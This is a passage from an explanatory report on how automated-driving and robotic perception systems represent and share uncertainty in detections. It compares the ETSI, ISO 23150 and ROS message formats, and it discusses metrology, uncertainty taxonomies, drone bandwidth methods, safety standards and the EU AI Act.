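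An empty list of objects may mean that the road is clear, that a parked van hides the kerb or that the camera has failed. A message should therefore outline the area the sensors cover and give the rate at which they detect objects in it. The probability that the area is empty also depends on how often objects are present. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of pedestrians and never raises a false alarm. When it reports nothing, the probability that someone is there is about 0.1% on a road where pedestrians are present 1% of the time, but about 9% at a crossing where they are present half the time.

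The last requirement is a code for the suspected failure mode. If a camera sends the code for low sun, the receiver can rely more on radar. The codes could come from the CV-HAZOP list or from factor trees like Williams's, as long as both teams use the same ones.

### The message that cars send each other

*Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, specifies a format that meets several of these requirements. The format is a radio message in which a car or roadside unit lists the objects its sensors have detected. By default, a car checks one to ten times a second whether to send a message.

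Each object has a position and a measurement time that accounts for processing delays. Every position, speed or angle comes with a margin of error at 95% confidence. The sender may add correlations between these errors. The receiver can then convert the margins into standard deviations, dividing by 1.96 if the errors are normally distributed, and rebuild a covariance matrix. The sender can also list several possible classes, with confidences totalling at most 100%. ETSI's data dictionary has separate codes for missing values. In the margin for acceleration, for example, 101 means "too large to state" and 102 means "unavailable".

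The format is strongest at describing areas that the sensors can't see. The sender gives each sensor's field of view and the confidence that it correctly detects objects and empty areas there. The receiver can work out the hidden area behind each object by drawing lines from the sensor past the object's corners, and a flag shows whether the stated confidence also applies in that area. But a single confidence figure covers both objects and empty areas and, as at the crossing, a good detection rate doesn't make it equally certain that a place is empty.

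The field for an object's existence is less satisfactory. ETSI defines "object perception quality" as the estimated likelihood that a detected object exists, but calculates it by averaging three ratings from 0 to 15 and rounding down. The first is a moving average of the detector's confidence, the second is a moving average of whether each attempt detected the object, and the third is the object's age in tenths of a second, capped at 15.

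Suppose a detector reports a new pedestrian with a steady confidence of 0.8. The ratings are 12, 15 and 0, so the quality is 9. After 1.5 seconds the quality rises to 14, although the detector's confidence has not changed. A patch of wet road that the detector has reported for 1.5 seconds with a confidence of 0.2 has a quality of 11, so it outranks the new pedestrian. Persistence is some evidence that an object is real, but false detections caused by dirt on a lens can also persist.

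ETSI's recommended settings allow a car to send only objects with a quality above 3. With the default weights, an object that the sensor detects on every attempt scores at least 5, and one that has been on the list for 1.2 seconds scores at least 4 even if the sensor has stopped detecting it. The threshold can therefore exclude only objects that have been on the list for less than 1.2 seconds and that the sensor has recently failed to detect. It is more likely to exclude the woman in the dark coat, whom the camera detects intermittently, than a steady false alarm.

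The formula comes from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a group of carmakers and suppliers. Its *Technical Report on CPM Object Quality* (2021) first defines object confidence as the confidence that an object "actually exists in reality". The wording it proposed to ETSI then defines existence as having been detected before and continuously since. The two definitions give different results whenever a detector repeatedly makes the same mistake.

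The text of the ETSI specification describes no field for the calibration data, the weather or a suspected failure mode. A car facing a low sun can lower the confidence for part of its view but can't give the reason. Receivers also can't easily measure a sender's reliability themselves, because cars change their identifiers to protect drivers from being tracked, and then report every object as new. A receiver therefore can't keep a long record of how often a particular car was right when it reported a confidence of 0.8.

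The format also allows double counting. A car may store objects received from other cars alongside its own, and could then rebroadcast them. The message can label a source as combined data, but linking an object to its sources is optional.

### Formats inside the car and the robot

ISO's *Logical interface between sensors and data fusion unit for automated driving functions* (2026), known as ISO 23150, covers the connection between a car's sensors and its fusion module. In June 2026, ISO replaced the 2023 edition with an eight-part series. In the final draft of part 2, ISO requires a sensor to report an existence probability for each potentially moving object, and a separate confidence for each class the sensor lists for that object. This avoids the confusion that arises when a detector gives one score for both.

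The error in position is a conditional field and the error in velocity is optional. A sensor may also supply the covariances between them. Free space has a separate interface, and an optional field records how long a person has been looking at the car. But the interface for moving objects has no field for a suspected failure mode or for the conditions in which the existence probability was calibrated. Another part of the series defines "supportive" sensor interfaces, where a warning about a dirty lens would naturally belong.

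Many robot developers connect their modules with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of software. Its usual message for an object detected in three dimensions, Detection3D, pairs each possible class with a score and a pose, meaning a position and orientation. The documentation allows the score to be either a probability or a confidence value, so developers have to agree separately on which one it is. The pose has a 6-by-6 covariance matrix, but velocity belongs in a different message with its own matrix, which leaves no place for the correlation between position and velocity. The pose's covariance matrix also starts out filled with zeros, so if a developer forgets to change them, the message literally describes a perfect measurement.

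| Requirement | ETSI message | ISO 23150-2, moving objects | ROS Detection3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Class confidence, and a quality figure that mixes existence with age | Separate existence probability and class confidence | One score per class, meaning left open |
| Calibration data and conditions | No field | No field | No field |
| Time | Time of measurement | Time to which the estimate applies | Time stamp |
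| Error dependence | Optional, within one object | Optional, within one object | Within the pose only |
| Areas not observed | Fields of view, shadows and confidence | Separate free-space interface | Separate grid message |
| Suspected failure mode | No field | No field | No field |

### One message for the pedestrian at dusk

A message that met all the requirements might look like this. The values are invented.

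| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Existence | 0.85 that a physical object is present |
| Class, if it exists | Pedestrian 0.73, signpost 0.25, other 0.02 |
| Position | 40 m ahead and 3 m to the right; standard deviations 1 m and 0.3 m |
| Sideways speed | 1.4 m/s towards the lane; standard deviation 0.2 m/s |
| Correlation of sideways position and speed errors | +0.4 |
| Time | Measured at 17:42:10.3; do not use after 17:42:10.8 |
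| Calibration record | No. 114: 2,000 boxes, dusk, dry roads, detector version 8.1 |
| Sources | Front camera only; no data from other vehicles |
| Area not observed | Right-hand kerb from 25 to 35 m, behind a parked van |
| Suspected failure mode | Low contrast in poor light |

Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 0.62, the score from the original example. With the separate values, the planner can determine that most of the doubt is about what the object is. The chance that nothing is there is 15%, and an object that seems to be moving towards the lane is worth checking again even if it might be a signpost.

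The correlation also increases the uncertainty of the prediction. The standard deviation of the woman's sideways position two seconds ahead is 0.59 metres, compared with 0.50 metres if the planner assumed that the errors were unrelated. The failure code is a reason to check the radar, and the gap behind the van is a reason to slow down even if the system has mistaken a signpost for a woman.

Most of these fields need not take up much bandwidth. ETSI already has cars send their sensor descriptions only about once a second, and a calibration record changes far less often. A car could broadcast the record occasionally and send only the record's number with each object it reports.

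### What metrology offers

Metrology, the science of measurement, already deals with part of this problem. Its standard reference, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), first published in 1993, requires a definition of the quantity being measured, which corresponds to naming the event. The GUM expresses uncertainty as a standard deviation and combines uncertainties with the covariance formula that Haralick applied to vision, including the terms for correlated errors. Anyone who reports a wider margin has to state the factor *k* by which they multiplied the standard deviation. For example, "40 metres ± 2 metres, *k* = 2" means that the standard deviation is 1 metre, which a reader could not work out if *k* were missing.

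The GUM also covers systematic errors, which a message can easily omit. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium notes that a covariance measures only the spread of results and leaves out any constant bias. A camera mounted half a degree off places someone 40 metres away about 35 centimetres too far to one side in every image, and averaging a thousand images doesn't remove the error. The GUM handles this by correcting for known biases and including the uncertainty of the correction in the total.

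"Pedestrian" is harder because it is a category and has no standard deviation. Metrologists call it a nominal property, and the GUM doesn't explain how to evaluate uncertainty for one. *A Metrological Framework for Uncertainty Evaluation in Machine Learning Classification Models* (Bilson et al., 2025) proposes extending the GUM to nominal properties by expressing the uncertainty as a probability for each category, along with statistics that summarise those probabilities. Its examples come from earth observation and medical diagnosis.

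A shared format would give classifiers and measuring instruments a common vocabulary, which is useful when a message contains both a class and a distance. It would not correct wrong probabilities, though. A detector with no label for deer would still mislabel a deer.

### The same word for different things

Teams that adopt common fields may still fill them in differently, because researchers don't agree on the terms. In *Surveying uncertainty representation*, Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 works on describing uncertainty in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as cars and power grids. For the "location" of uncertainty alone, they found nine definitions under five names. The definitions listed 26 possible locations, 24 of which varied in meaning. One work used "occurrence uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether an event happens,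 while another used it to mean doubt about whether an object exists.

One proposal is a single model with agreed terms, built on an existing industry standard. It records which component the uncertainty belongs to and whether that component acts autonomously. In its example of a car camera, noise in the image is aleatory (another word for aleatoric), while dust on the lens is epistemic because moving the camera could partly remove the problem. An engineer who uses "epistemic" only for uncertainty that more training data would reduce would call the dust aleatory. A receiver that used this label to choose its response could therefore choose wrongly, so the code "dirt on lens" would be more useful than either term.

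Their risk scale multiplies a probability from 0 to 1 by a severity from 1 to 10 and rescales the result to a range of 0 to 100. They give a risk of 40 for a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 8, but the stated rule gives 4. If one company followed the rule and another copied the example, the two companies' scores would differ by a factor of ten.

The review supports the case for common definitions, but the proposed model has had little testing. Mäkelburg and colleagues demonstrate it by describing a few parts of an imaginary car. They don't test whether two teams using it would describe the same camera in the same way.

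### Using uncertainty to decide what to send

Systems that share comparable uncertainties can also use them to save bandwidth. *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (Hao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to drones that watch the same area from different positions. Each drone divides the ground into a grid and calculates two values for every cell. The request value is high where the drone's sensors see poorly or its detection score is close to the threshold. The supply value is high where the drone has probably found an object and is certain about it. A drone multiplies its own supply value by the other drone's request value and sends only the cells with the highest products. If the other drone's request is 0.9 and its own supply is 0.8, the cell scores 0.72, so the drone sends it before a cell that the other drone already sees well.

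They tested the method on simulated traffic junctions observed by four drones. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true vehicle positions, where 1 is perfect.

| What the drones share | Data rate (megabits per second) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.326 |
| Detection results | about 0.01 | 0.514 |
| Detection results, using uncertainty | about 0.01 | 0.535 |
| Internal feature maps, best published result | about 100 | 0.540 |
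| Camera images | about 1,000 | 0.545 |

Drones that used uncertainty did almost as well as drones that shared full images, while sending roughly a hundred-thousandth of the data. But about 90% of their improvement over working alone came simply from sharing detection results. The extra gain from uncertainty may also be smaller than it looks. In a separate test of the method's components, the complete version scored only 0.522. In that test, adding the detector's uncertainty about objects to the request improved the overlap by 0.005, while favouring cells that probably contain an object improved it by 0.018.

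The method has the same weakness as other uses of a detector's own confidence. If a drone overlooks someone in a well-covered area and gives the cell a score near zero, its request value for that cell is low, and it may never receive the report that would correct the mistake.

Cars could run into a related problem when the radio channel is full. ETSI suggests several ways to rank objects so that the least valuable can be left out. One compares the car's class confidence with the highest confidence that other cars have broadcast for the same object. Suppose one car calls an object a signpost with a badly calibrated 0.95, and another calls it a pedestrian with a well-calibrated 0.8. The second car's report has the lower priority, so it is left out. Another method gives low priority to objects that many cars have already reported, which saves bandwidth but also removes independent confirmation.

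### Safety standards and legal duties

Safety standards require engineers to document much of the information that these messages lack. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as when a system misses a pedestrian in glare. It requires engineers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the known ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and adds requirements for training and test data, the safety argument and monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. None of the three prescribes the fields of a perception message. A calibration record or failure code could refer to the documents these standards require, so that an engineer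 investigating a message can find the evidence behind it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect its performance. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and requires the instructions to declare the accuracy metrics. Neither article requires a calibrated probability for each output. A provider could report an overall accuracy, list fog as a known limitation, and still deliver a detector that gives its errors in fog a confidence score of 0.99.

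These articles mostly don't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval rules and requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For other products, the Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company planning in December 2026 should therefore check the amended timetable.

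### One format or several

A single format would reduce the number of converters needed. Ten formats need 90 one-way converters if each must work with all the others, but only 20 if each converts to and from a common format. Engineers could also reuse the same calibration tests and monitors. However, a converter can't add information that the original message lacks. To turn a ROS score into the existence probability that ISO requires, a programmer would have to guess what the score meant or calibrate it again.

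Different applications also need different information. Radiology software needs to identify the scanner and the kind of patients in the calibration data, but it doesn't need a pedestrian's speed or an expiry time of half a second. A format that covered both radiology and driving would consist largely of optional fields, and two systems could comply with it while reporting little of the same information. Optional fields are already a problem in driving, where a car can follow ETSI's specification without sending the correlation between position and speed.

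A small common core with separate formats for each industry therefore seems more promising. The core would define how to name an event, identify a calibration record, list sources, mark unobserved areas and distinguish a missing value from zero. Carmakers and hospitals could then add their own classes, time limits and failure codes.

Before relying on each other's confidence scores, two teams could run their detectors on the same labelled images, taken in the conditions where they plan to exchange messages. If detections scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time for one team and 62% of the time for the other, the scores are not yet comparable, even if every field in their messages matches.
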